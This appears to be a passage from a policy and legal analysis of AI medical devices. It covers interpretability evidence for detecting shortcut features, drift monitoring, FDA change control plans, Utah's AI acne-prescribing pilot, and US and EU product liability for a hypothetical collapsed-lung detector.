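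If reviewers use internal evidence to choose tests, errors in that evidence do limited harm. A false alarm means the company runs an extra comparison, and a missed shortcut leaves the reviewer no worse off than before, unless the reviewer treats a lack of flags as proof that nothing is wrong. But the risk of a misleading result grows with the number of comparisons. Fel and colleagues' AI model flagged 38 features as possible shortcuts. If a reviewer asked for a separate comparison for each, about two would look statistically significant by chance at the usual 5% level. The reviewer should set a stricter threshold or confirm any difference on new patients.

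### When there are too few patients

Some patient groups are too small for a good direct test. Suppose the makers of the hypothetical detector want approval for patients with a rare lung disease that causes repeated collapses, and can find only 12 suitable X-rays. Even if the detector caught the collapse in all 12, its true failure rate could be as high as 22%.

The company might offer an internal analysis in place of data from the missing patients. If the detector has been accurate in thousands of other patients because it finds the edge of the lung, and it uses the same features in the 12 patients, there is some reason to expect similar accuracy. FDA has proposed something close to this for gene therapies, where a well-supported mechanism could justify extending a proven product to patients with other mutations. It has not proposed this for AI devices, but a company could argue for it because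 FDA must consider the least burdensome way of evaluating them.

The best objection is that the rare disease may introduce new problems. If it fills the lungs with cysts, the cyst walls could look like the edge of a collapsed lung, and a detector that correctly relies on that edge would raise false alarms. Proof that the network uses the right feature in ordinary patients would not reveal this problem. The 12 X-rays also limit the internal experiment, since researchers can only see how the network responds to the examples they have.

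A regulator could reasonably require fewer patients from a rare group if the company has mechanistic evidence, but it should still require some. The company should already have good outcome evidence in a similar group, and approval should depend on collecting more cases from the rare one.

### Devices that predict future disease

Software that predicts disease may have plenty of patients to be tested on, but their outcomes take years to appear. In May 2025 Clairity announced that FDA had authorised Clairity Breast, which uses an ordinary mammogram to estimate a woman's risk of developing breast cancer within five years. According to Applied Radiology's *FDA Clears First AI Tool to Predict 5-Year Breast Cancer Risk* (2025), it uses subtle patterns that people may not be able to see. AuntMinnie's *Clairity deploys AI for breast cancer risk prediction* reports that the software works separately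 from the radiologist's reading and produces a percentage that doctors can give to patients.

FDA has since cleared more of these devices through the 510(k) route. TumorSight Risk uses MRI scans and other data to estimate a patient's chance of remaining free of recurrence for five and ten years, according to OncLive's *FDA Clears TumorSight Risk, an MRI-Derived AI Recurrence Tool* (2026). Hall (2026), in *Mammography News*, reports the clearance of Mammo Risk, which estimates five-year breast cancer risk and also works with three-dimensional mammograms.

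A radiologist who disagrees with the hypothetical detector can look at the lung again, but nobody can check from a mammogram that a woman's five-year cancer risk is 3% rather than 2%. This makes mechanistic evidence more attractive, but regulators still have outcome evidence, because companies can run the software on old scans and see who later developed cancer. FDA's decision on Clairity Breast listed inaccurate risk estimates as a danger and clinical performance evidence as a way to control it. TumorSight Risk's makers had retrospective data in which cancer returned in the high-risk category at about 2.8 times the rate in the comparison group (hazard ratio 2.81).

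To test a five-year prediction, a company needs scans at least five years old, and many will come from machines that hospitals have since replaced. If the software's score depends partly on the machine, its estimates could be wrong for today's patients, and nobody would know from their outcomes for another five years.

An internal analysis could warn sooner that a risk score depends on the type of machine, by finding features that respond to the machine and measuring how much they affect the score. It would be less useful for showing that the rest of the score is sound. When a model detects collapsed lungs, a radiologist can say whether a feature matches a known sign of the condition. But if a cancer risk model relies on a texture that no doctor recognises, the texture could be an early sign of cancer or a shortcut, and only outcomes can show whether it predicts cancer in new groups of women.

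Holm's argument for explanations is also most convincing for these devices. A woman with a high score may have months to decide about extra scans or preventive treatment, and she could reasonably ask what the score is based on. If nobody can name the pattern that raised it, her doctor can only tell her how well the software has performed in similar women.

Even here, a direct test may be better once the reviewer suspects a particular problem. The company could find women whose clinic changed machines between two yearly mammograms and compare their scores before and after. A rise or fall across the whole group, without a similar change at clinics that kept their machines, would suggest that the score depends on the machine. This test would take weeks rather than five years and would not require access to the network's internals.

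## Using internal evidence to monitor and update an approved device

Regulators approve a device on evidence from particular patients, machines and clinical habits. If any of these change later, the device can become less accurate even if its software stays the same. This is called drift. Evidence about a network's internals could help a company notice drift or check that an update hasn't introduced a new fault, but cheaper monitoring can catch some of the same problems.

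### Why performance drifts and why it is hard to see

An algorithm can become less accurate when its inputs change. *The lucent yet opaque challenge of regulating artificial intelligence in radiology* gives the example of a hospital that switches to MRI machines with stronger magnets. Yoo and Bailey, in *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, list other causes that FDA has recognised, including new patient populations, changing disease patterns and cyberattacks.

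In other cases the inputs look the same but no longer mean the same thing. If a hospital began giving antibiotics to everyone with a fever, an antibiotics order would be a weaker sign of sepsis, and a model that relied on such orders would become less accurate.

Measuring a device's accuracy requires knowing patients' true diagnoses. For software that predicts whether a patient will develop cancer within five years, most of those diagnoses come years too late for monitoring. A good sepsis warning may lead doctors to prevent the illness, which makes a correct alert look false. When software finds no sign of disease, often nobody checks whether the result was right.

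Suppose a hospital moves the hypothetical collapsed-lung detector from its wards, where 80% of patients with a collapsed lung have chest drains, to its emergency department, where 10% do. As calculated earlier, its sensitivity falls from 88% to 63.5%. The department takes 400 X-rays a week, 20 of which show a collapsed lung.

The hospital could compare the detector's answers with radiologists' reports. If the reports were always right, about 24 collapsed lungs, or little more than a week of cases, would usually be enough to reveal the fall in performance. But a radiologist who gets no alert may also overlook a small collapse that the detector missed, and the report would then agree with the detector.

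An independent review of a random 10% of the X-rays would avoid that problem, but it would include only two collapsed lungs a week, so finding 24 would take about 12 weeks. In that time the detector would miss about 88 of 240 collapsed lungs, compared with about 29 at its old sensitivity.

### How many devices have planned surveillance

Konrad and colleagues' figure of 9.0% for devices with a prospective surveillance study comes from the preprint *Health Disparities and Reporting Gaps in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Enabled Medical Devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024). *npj Digital Medicine* later published it as *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices*. The review used FDA's public documents for devices authorised between 1995 and 2023.

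Companies may still monitor the other 91%. FDA publishes these documents when it authorises a device, so they leave out any study planned later, and a company may monitor its product without publishing the plan. The preprint is also carelessly written in places. It gives the share of devices with data on race or ethnicity as 3.6% in one passage and 14.5% in another.

Reports of harm don't fill the gap. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found reported adverse events for 5.2% of the AI devices cleared by July 2023, and recalls for 5.8%. Both rates were lower than for other 510(k) devices. AI devices may be safer, or people may rarely recognise their failures. A hospital will probably report a broken pump, but when an AI device misses a collapsed lung, the mistake may look like ordinary human error. *A general framework for governing marketed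 AI/ML medical devices* says it is unclear how well FDA's database of adverse events captures the problems of AI.

### Change control plans and the 2025 request for comment

A company that finds drift will usually want to retrain its model, but a significant change to a cleared device can require a new application. A predetermined change control plan lets the company agree on certain changes with FDA in advance. FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If an update stays within the plan, the company documents it internally. Yoo and Bailey explain that an update outside the plan may need a focused review or a new submission.

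The makers of the hypothetical detector could propose to retrain it every year on recent X-rays, and to release each new version only if it catches at least 85% of collapsed lungs both with and without drains. They could add a condition on how the network works, for example that removing information about drains from its internal representations must lower sensitivity by less than 2 percentage points. The FDA doesn't ask for such a condition, but a company could volunteer one.

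According to *From Bench to Bedside*, FDA's 2025 draft guidance also says manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan", partly because models can be very sensitive to changes in their inputs. A company can cite its plan in an application as a way of controlling risk.

In September 2025 FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, with comments due by December 1. Yoo and Bailey list six topics:

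- measures of performance
- methods and infrastructure for evaluation, including expert review
- sources and quality of data
- triggers for further assessment
- how people use the devices
- practical barriers and incentives

None of the topics is about internal computations, though a change inside a network could serve as a trigger for further assessment.

### Accepting more uncertainty before approval

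In its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, FDA asked whether it should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks in return for more monitoring once the device is on the market. The monitoring could include repeating the benchmark tests, having independent clinicians review samples of real cases, and watching for drift. FDA also asked whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of this monitoring.

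Innolitics strongly supports the trade. It argues that a study before approval tests one version on one population, months before launch, and can bankrupt a company that has nothing to sell yet. Monitoring can catch failures that no earlier study would have predicted. Innolitics helps companies bring such devices to market, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome, but it is right that a study before launch can't measure later drift.

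Others welcomed the monitoring but questioned who would do it. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that current monitoring standards are too loose and that vendors don't always keep their products working well. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, expected FDA to rely heavily on companies for updates. Arnold & Porter notes that FDA is asking how to divide the work among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and others.

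Relaxing the demands before approval is reasonable only if monitoring finds failures quickly and harm is limited in the meantime. In the emergency department above, a 10% review would have taken about three months to find the failure. A regulator that did this would need to require a much larger review at first or limit how many patients the device could affect.

### Utah's acne pilot

Utah has tried such limits. In October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which AI writes first prescriptions for mild or moderate acne. The system chooses from approved skin treatments on the basis of photographs of the face and structured medical information. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

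1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it.
2. For the next stage, covering 500 patients, the system prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions daily.
3. After that, physicians review a sample every week.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a slightly different account. Two physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage. Reviews are weekly in the second stage and monthly in the third, where they cover at least 10% of cases. To leave the first stage, a company needs at least 95% agreement between the AI and physicians, and no missed "hard stops", across hundreds of cases. Hard stops are rules that block a prescription, for example if a patient is pregnant, is under 18 or has severe acne. A serious adverse event returns the system to full physician review.

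Utah therefore loosens oversight according to results rather than time. Those results are more reassuring when they come from more cases. If physicians agreed with a system 90% of the time overall, it would still reach at least 95% agreement in about 6% of tests on 100 patients. If only five of those patients should have triggered a hard stop, catching all five would be consistent with a system that misses up to 45% of such patients. The requirement for hundreds of cases helps, but agreement with a physician doesn't show that a patient's skin improved.

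Utah's published requirements don't mention evidence about the model's internal computations. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, applicants describe their product's "technical foundation" and provide a demonstration that officials can try to break, and they may include diagrams of the architecture. After launch, companies report agreement rates, hard stops, referrals to physicians and complaints, and independent auditors examine records of decisions.

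That seems sensible for much of this system. Anyone can read a rule that blocks patients under 18, but the limit on severity is harder to check if a network judges severity from a photograph, because the judgement could depend on the lighting. Even then, the company could start by photographing the same faces in different light.

### A change in features as an early alarm

To monitor the invented detector's internal features, the company could record before approval how often each important feature is active in a reference set of X-rays. Each week, its software would calculate the same figures for a hospital's new X-rays. If a figure changed by more than chance would explain, the company would investigate using cases with reliable diagnoses.

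Suppose, for simplicity, that the drain feature is active only when there is a drain, and that only patients with collapsed lungs have drains. The feature would be active in about 16 of 400 X-rays with the old mix of patients, but in about 2 of 400 in the emergency department. With the old mix, a count of 2 or fewer would occur by chance about once in 80,000 weeks, so the alarm would probably sound in the first week, without anyone needing to know the patients' diagnoses.

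Counting the detector's alerts would reveal the change much more slowly. If the detector wrongly flags 10% of patients without a collapsed lung, the weekly count would fall only from about 56 to 51, while chance moves it up or down by about 7. It would take roughly eight weeks to distinguish the average fall from chance, using a threshold of two standard errors.

But the company could track the detector's scores instead of just counting alerts. If the detector gives very high scores to patients with drains, those scores would become rare in the emergency department, and the company might notice just as soon. It could also run a separate drain detector on the X-rays. Neither method requires access to the network's internals, but monitoring features could reveal a change nobody had thought to count, and suggest what had changed.

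Monitoring many features also produces false alarms. If the company tested 1,000 features every week at the usual 5% level, it would expect about 50 false alarms a week when nothing had changed. Dividing the 5% threshold by 1,000 would keep the chance of any false alarm in a week to about 5% at most, or up to two or three false alarms a year for each hospital. With 200 hospitals, the company could still face about 500 a year. The stricter threshold would also delay the detection of small changes.

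Experiments with drift detectors give some support to the simpler methods. In 2019 Stephan Rabanser, Stephan Günnemann and Zachary Lipton compared several ways of detecting changes in sets of images. The best overall approach compared the probabilities that an existing classifier gave to old and new images. It outperformed comparing the raw images or versions compressed by an autoencoder. These probabilities are outputs, so a company could use this approach without looking at individual features.

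In 2024 Ali Kore and colleagues tested drift detectors on hospital chest X-rays, including images from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. They found that a model's accuracy was a poor guide to whether its inputs had changed, and that detection depended heavily on the number of images. A company that waits for accuracy to fall could therefore miss a real change in the device's patients. But a drift detector may also raise an alarm about a harmless change.

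These studies did not test whether monitoring named features from a sparse autoencoder gives earlier warnings or fewer false alarms than monitoring outputs. To justify the extra work, a company would have to compare the two methods on the same weeks of hospital data, at the same false-alarm rate, and count how many harmful changes each one caught.

Activations also can't reveal drift that changes what an input means without changing the images. As long as nobody updates the network, the same X-ray always produces the same activations, so they can change only if the images change. If doctors' behaviour altered the meaning of an input, as in the antibiotics example, the activations could look normal while accuracy fell, and detecting the drop would require comparing the device's outputs with true diagnoses.

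### Comparing a model before and after an update

An update changes the network itself, so the company can compare the old and new versions on the same X-rays. Suppose both versions of the hypothetical detector catch 90% of collapsed lungs in the company's test, but removing information about drains lowers sensitivity by 3 percentage points in the old version and 25 in the new one. This suggests that the new version relies more on drains, which the company would not have seen from overall accuracy, so it should test the new version on patients without drains before releasing it.

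After retraining the detector, the company should compare how removing the same information affects the old and new versions. Comparing lists of features would be less useful, because retraining can change how a network represents information, and an autoencoder trained on the old version may describe the new one badly. Training another autoencoder could produce a different list even if the detector still relied on the same things. The company should specify its comparison method in the change control plan before seeing the results.

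It would also need to know how much this effect varies by chance, which it could estimate by retraining the old version several times on the same data, changing only the random starting values. If the effect of removing drain information ranged from 2 to 24 points across these copies, a result of 25 would be little evidence that the new data caused the problem. The new version might still be unsafe, since its reliance on drains matters whatever caused it.

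A simpler check is to have a radiologist examine the X-rays on which the two versions disagree. If nearly all the newly caught cases had drains, the company would know to test whether the new version relies on them. Like a review of mistakes, this check could fail if every collapsed lung in the test set had a drain.

### When the model belongs to another company

Device makers that rent another company's model usually can't run these checks, and the supplier may change the model without involving them. In the 2026 paper, FDA asks how device makers should detect and evaluate such changes.

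A device maker could rerun a fixed set of tests every night to catch unexpected changes to a supplier's model. Innolitics asked FDA in 2024 whether this would be enough. The tests would catch changes that affected the model's answers to the test questions, but could miss a change that affected only unusual questions. The device maker could also negotiate to keep a fixed version of the model or to receive notice of updates.

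Monitoring the model's internals would require the supplier to do the analysis or give the device maker access. The supplier could send weekly counts of selected features without sharing the model's weights, but the device maker would have to trust those counts. A device maker that runs a model with downloadable weights on its own computers can keep the version it tested, examine the activations itself, and compare any replacement with that version before patients use it.

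## What mechanistic evidence changes in a liability case

Suppose the FDA cleared the invented detector through the 510(k) route, and a hospital uses it in its emergency department. A young man arrives with chest pain. His X-ray shows a partly collapsed lung and no chest drain. The detector doesn't flag the image, the radiologist also misses the collapse, and the hospital sends him home. Overnight the lung collapses completely, and he suffers brain damage from lack of oxygen. He sues the radiologist and the company, and his lawyers ask for the company's records of what its network relies on.

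### The claim against the radiologist

In a malpractice case, the patient has to show that the radiologist did worse than a reasonably competent radiologist would have, and that this caused the injury. Both sides usually call other radiologists as experts. Here they would argue about whether the edge of the lung was visible on the X-ray, and an analysis of the detector's network wouldn't help them much.

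Jurors may judge a missed abnormality harshly. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once someone points out an abnormality and jurors can see it for themselves, it is hard to convince them that a trained specialist could reasonably have missed it.

How the network works matters more if the radiologist says they were reassured because the detector flagged nothing. That is a poor excuse if the label warned that the device often misses collapsed lungs in patients without drains. If the company knew about the problem and left it off the label, the radiologist can blame the company.

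An explanation on the screen could also become evidence. *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Systems for Healthcare* (2025) argues that explanations should help physicians challenge an AI system's output. A patient's lawyer could then ask why the radiologist didn't challenge the output when the heatmap highlighted the wrong part of the chest, even though experiments have found that clinicians often miss such errors.

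### How mock jurors judge radiologists who use AI

In 2025 Michael Bernstein and colleagues published an experiment in *NEJM AI* in which 1,334 American adults acted as jurors. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), the cases involved a radiologist who had missed either bleeding in the brain or an abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly varied what participants were told about AI. In the brain case, 56.3% sided with the patient when the radiologist had not used AI, and 72.9% did when AI had flagged the bleed but the radiologist had not. When AI had missed it too, 50.0% sided with the patient, but the difference from the result without AI could be due to chance.

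The injured man's case resembles the last of these, because the detector and the radiologist made the same mistake. But if the detector relies on drains, its result does little to support the radiologist's reading, since it would probably have failed to flag many patients like him. Evidence of this shortcut could therefore weaken the radiologist's defence as well as the company's.

The researchers also told some participants how often the AI was wrong. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that this led them to judge radiologists who had disagreed with the AI less harshly. A large share of alerts can be false when a disease is uncommon. In the emergency department described earlier, with 20 collapsed lungs among 400 X-rays a week, the detector would raise about 13 correct alerts and 38 false ones. A juror who knew that about three quarters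 of the alerts were false might think it reasonable to overrule one.

How the radiologist used the AI seems to matter too. In a 2026 experiment, nearly 300 mock jurors considered a case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged (Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*). One group heard that the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had. The other heard that the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. The second group sided with the patient less often, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026).

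Research on treatment advice points the same way. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI recommendation and the patient was harmed. Accepting the advice protected the doctor when the AI had recommended standard care, but rejecting advice to do something unusual gave no similar protection. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, studied the same question for countries where court-appointed experts decide, rather than lay jurors.

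None of these experiments varied the explanation that came with the AI's answer. The closest information they tested was error rates, which are outcome evidence. It is therefore unknown whether hearing that a network contained a "drain feature" would sway a jury, or whether jurors would care that the company had tested the feature by removing it. Mock jurors also read short summaries rather than hearing opposing experts and deliberating as real jurors do, and most malpractice claims never reach a jury.

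### Claims against the maker

Sreekumar and Horton's *Liability and Preemption in the New Regulatory Framework of Data Driven Healthcare* lists manufacturing defect, design defect and failure to warn as the three main theories of American product liability. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a bad weld in a pump. This theory rarely fits software, because every copy is the same.

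In many states, the test for a design defect is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The patient could argue that the company should have trained the detector on more patients without drains, or penalised it for relying on drains. A failure-to-warn claim covers risks that the company knew or should have known about but left out of its instructions. Because American courts have disagreed about whether software is a "product", the patient would probably also claim ordinary negligence, arguing that a careful company would have tested the detector on patients like him.

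### When federal law blocks the claim

Before the case reaches a jury, the company may argue preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. When Congress gave FDA authority over medical devices in 1976, it barred states from imposing safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The Supreme Court has held that these state requirements can include the duties state courts enforce in injury lawsuits.

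The effect of mechanistic evidence depends on how the device reached the market. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst in a patient's artery. The catheter had premarket approval, so FDA had reviewed its design and label in detail, and the Supreme Court held that a state jury couldn't demand a different design or label. *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) concerned a pacemaker wire cleared through 510(k). The Court allowed that lawsuit because FDA had checked mainly whether the wire was equivalent to an older one, not whether it was safe. The Court noted that FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours reviewing a premarket approval application and 20 hours reviewing a 510(k).

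*Lohr* is the more important case for AI, since nearly all AI devices go through 510(k). Kim criticises this route as designed "to eliminate requirements for safety and efficacy testing", but the same weakness allows injured patients to sue.

Sreekumar and Horton explain that some courts have also found preemption for class II devices when FDA's special controls specifically addressed the issue in dispute. For example, if those controls prescribed the wording of a warning, a patient might not be able to argue that it should have been stronger.

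If the invented detector had premarket approval instead, the patient couldn't use an internal audit to argue that the approved design was defective, even if the audit proved that the network relied on drains. He would need a "parallel" claim, which alleges that the company broke a federal requirement that matches an existing duty under state law. In *Stengel v. Medtronic* (2013), a federal appeals court allowed a claim that a company had failed to report known risks to FDA. A post-approval audit could support a similar claim if it showed what the company knew and when.

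If the company had hidden an unfavourable audit from FDA, the patient couldn't sue over the deception itself, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001) that policing fraud on FDA is the agency's job. But in a 510(k) case, the patient could still use the audit as evidence of a defect or of what the company knew.

### What an internal audit could prove

An audit is probably most powerful as evidence that the company knew about a danger. Suppose an engineer wrote before launch that the detector relied on drains, and the company then sold it without further tests or a warning. The patient's lawyers could use the engineer's note to show what the company knew, and would hardly need to explain what a sparse autoencoder is. In many states, consciously disregarding a known danger can also lead to punitive damages.

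The patient has easier ways to prove a design defect than using the audit. In one, his experts would run the detector on X-rays with and without drains and show the gap in sensitivity. The audit would help if the company blamed the gap on something other than drains.

Causation is harder to prove. The man had no drain, so the drain feature was presumably inactive on his X-ray, and switching it off would change nothing. His experts could add a realistic drain to the image and see whether the score jumped. A jump would show that the detector responds to drains, but not that a better detector would have caught his collapsed lung. The most direct test is to train a version of the detector without the shortcut and run it on his X-ray.

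If nobody had kept the original image, the experts might have to rely on averages. Suppose the detector catches 60 of 100 similar patients and the alternative catches 85. At most 60 of those 85 are patients the detector also caught, so the alternative must catch at least 25 of the 40 the detector missed, or 62.5%. The alternative would therefore more likely than not have flagged this patient. But the patient must also show that a flag would have led someone to treat him, and no analysis of the network can help him do that. If the chance of treatment was 70%, and independent of the chance of a flag, the overall chance would be only about 44%.

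*Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* describes the "black box" as one of the main obstacles to establishing causation when AI contributes to an error. That may be true when nobody has access to the software. With a working copy and the patient's X-ray, experts can learn a lot about what caused the error by changing the input or the design, without having to explain how the network works.

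A favourable audit could support a defence of due care. A company that had looked for shortcuts, disclosed all its analyses and tested the model on patients without drains would be much better placed against a negligence claim than one that had done nothing. An audit alone would be a weak defence if the company had skipped the simpler test on patients without drains.

Either side would also have to get the evidence admitted. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an expert's testimony must come from reliable methods, reliably applied. Judges commonly ask whether other researchers have tested a method, how often it is wrong and whether specialists accept it. A properly controlled experiment that removes a feature might pass. A claim about a circuit would be easier to challenge, since competent analysts can reach conflicting conclusions about the same network.

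### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

If the injury happened in the European Union, the patient might not have to explain the network. Directive (EU) 2024/2853, whose text Lexaris reproduces, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, explicitly including software, even if they were not at fault. The patient has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but several rules make this easier.

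Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public can rightly expect or that the law requires. If a product's purpose is to prevent harm, courts must consider whether it failed to prevent it. The directive gives the example of a smoke alarm. A detector of collapsed lungs seems similar, although no one can expect it to catch every case.

Once the patient has presented enough to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence "at its disposal", but only as far as is necessary and proportionate. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable way. Under the directive, the court can order disclosure of a trade secret and take steps to keep it confidential, although the law firm Gleiss Lutz describes trade secrets as an exception to the duty to disclose in *Product Liability / Product Compliance*.

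A company may have to create new documents by compiling or classifying evidence it already has, but it probably wouldn't have to run a new experiment on the network. A court could perhaps order access to the model so that the patient's expert could run one.

The directive also tells courts to presume a defect, a causal link or both in certain situations:

| What the patient shows | What the court presumes |
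|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence as ordered | A defect |
| The product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction caused the harm in normal use | A defect |
| The product is defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | A causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Whichever of these is too hard to prove, or both |

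The last row was written with AI in mind. The directive's reasons why proof may be too difficult include machine learning, innovative medical devices, and a causal link that would require the patient "to explain the inner workings of an AI system". The patient doesn't even have to explain what makes the system hard to understand. Ordinary tests showing that the detector often misses patients without drains could be enough to make a defect likely.

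The company can rebut any of these presumptions, so mechanistic evidence may be more useful to the defence than to the patient. If the company could show that the network used the edge of the lung to detect a collapse, and that this collapse was too small to appear on the image, it might rebut the presumption of causation. It could also argue that a clear, well-tested audit made the case easier to prove, so the patient should meet the normal burden of proof. Showing that it took due care would not be a defence, because liability under the directive does not depend on fault.

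### Where the new rules apply

The directive covers products that reach the market from December 9, 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), issued in May, made the start date one day earlier than in the original text. The 1985 directive still covers earlier products. But if the company substantially modifies its detector through an update after that date, the modified version counts as a new product.

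Member states have to write the directive into national law, and many are late. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and five had made no known progress. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that Germany's parliament passed its law in October, to take effect on December 9. If a country misses the deadline, a patient there generally can't sue a private company under the directive itself, although courts should interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

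The national laws will also differ. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reports that Denmark's draft expressly lets courts order newly compiled documents, whereas Finland's limits orders to how a company presents existing evidence. Reed Smith adds that Finland and Sweden use less demanding language for the "excessive difficulties" test, which could help patients in AI cases.

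The directive doesn't cover a claim that the radiologist or hospital was careless. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have eased the burden of proof in fault-based claims involving AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules, while a leading centre-right member argued that the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). For now, the patient's claim against the hospital depends on national law.

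### The incentive not to look

A company that examines its neural network may create the best evidence against itself. In the United States, the patient's lawyers can demand the company's internal reports unless a privilege protects them. Having a lawyer supervise the audit may not protect the reports in Europe. Reed Smith warns that many EU member states don't protect communications with in-house lawyers.

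Ignorance is not a complete defence, however. Under American law, a manufacturer can be liable for risks it should have known about, and it is generally expected to know what experts in its field know. The EU directive has a "development risk" defence for defects that nobody could have discovered, but this is judged by the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, "not the actual knowledge" of the company. If a radiologist could have found the drain problem by sorting 300 X-rays into two groups, the defence fails. Better interpretability methods will narrow the defence further. According to Freeman and colleagues, Finland doesn't plan to offer it.

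Whether it pays to look depends on what the company does next and how likely patients are to sue. Suppose, as before, that there is a 30% chance that the detector relies on drains, and an audit catches 80% of real shortcuts but raises a false alarm for 20% of sound detectors. Checking an alarm costs $1 million, and repairing a real fault costs another $2 million. Ignoring a correct alarm makes the resulting claims 50% more expensive. Leaving aside the price of the audit, these are the company's expected costs:

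| Company's choice | If a shortcut would lead to $10 million in claims | If it would lead to $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't look | $3.0 million | $0.3 million |
| Looks and acts on alarms | $1.5 million | $0.9 million |
| Looks and ignores alarms | $4.2 million | $0.4 million |

Examining how a model works and acting on the findings is a company's cheapest choice when liability claims are expensive, but the company saves money by not looking if claims cost it little. Claims may often cost little in medical AI, because patients may never learn that software was involved. Companies then have a financial reason not to look, in addition to the fear of creating evidence, because other people bear most of the harm.

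### Possible remedies

A self-audit privilege would keep a company's internal analysis out of court. Some American courts have protected hospitals' reviews of their own mistakes, and in 2005 Congress created a privilege for safety information that health care providers collect for patient safety organisations. Extending this protection to device makers would make engineers more willing to write down what they find, but an injured patient could lose the only document showing that the company knew about a fault. If the privilege covered the analysis but not the model or test data, the patient's experts could repeat the work at the patient's expense. A narrower version could protect only companies that report a fault to FDA and fix it promptly.

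A safe harbour would go further and limit liability for companies that meet certain conditions. The RISE Act, a bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would give AI developers immunity from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their products, provided the developers publish specified information about their models. This would reward disclosure, but it could leave a radiologist to pay for a fault in the software. Granting immunity for a clean mechanistic audit would be especially risky, because a company could run several audits and submit only the best result.

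Regulators could instead require every company to check its models for shortcuts, so that careful companies would no longer be the only ones with damaging evidence in their files. However, mechanistic methods are not yet reliable enough to justify requiring full audits from everyone. Requiring companies to report accuracy separately for patients with and without drains would be much easier to justify, and would remove most of the advantage of not knowing whether a model uses this shortcut.

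Courts could also treat a company's failure to look for shortcuts as evidence of carelessness. Negligence law already allows this, and the approach leaves the patient's evidence intact. But a jury would have to decide, after someone has been hurt, which of many possible analyses a careful company would have run. Drains are an easy case because researchers have written about that shortcut since 2019. If nobody had described a shortcut, a company could reasonably reply that it had no way of knowing where to look.
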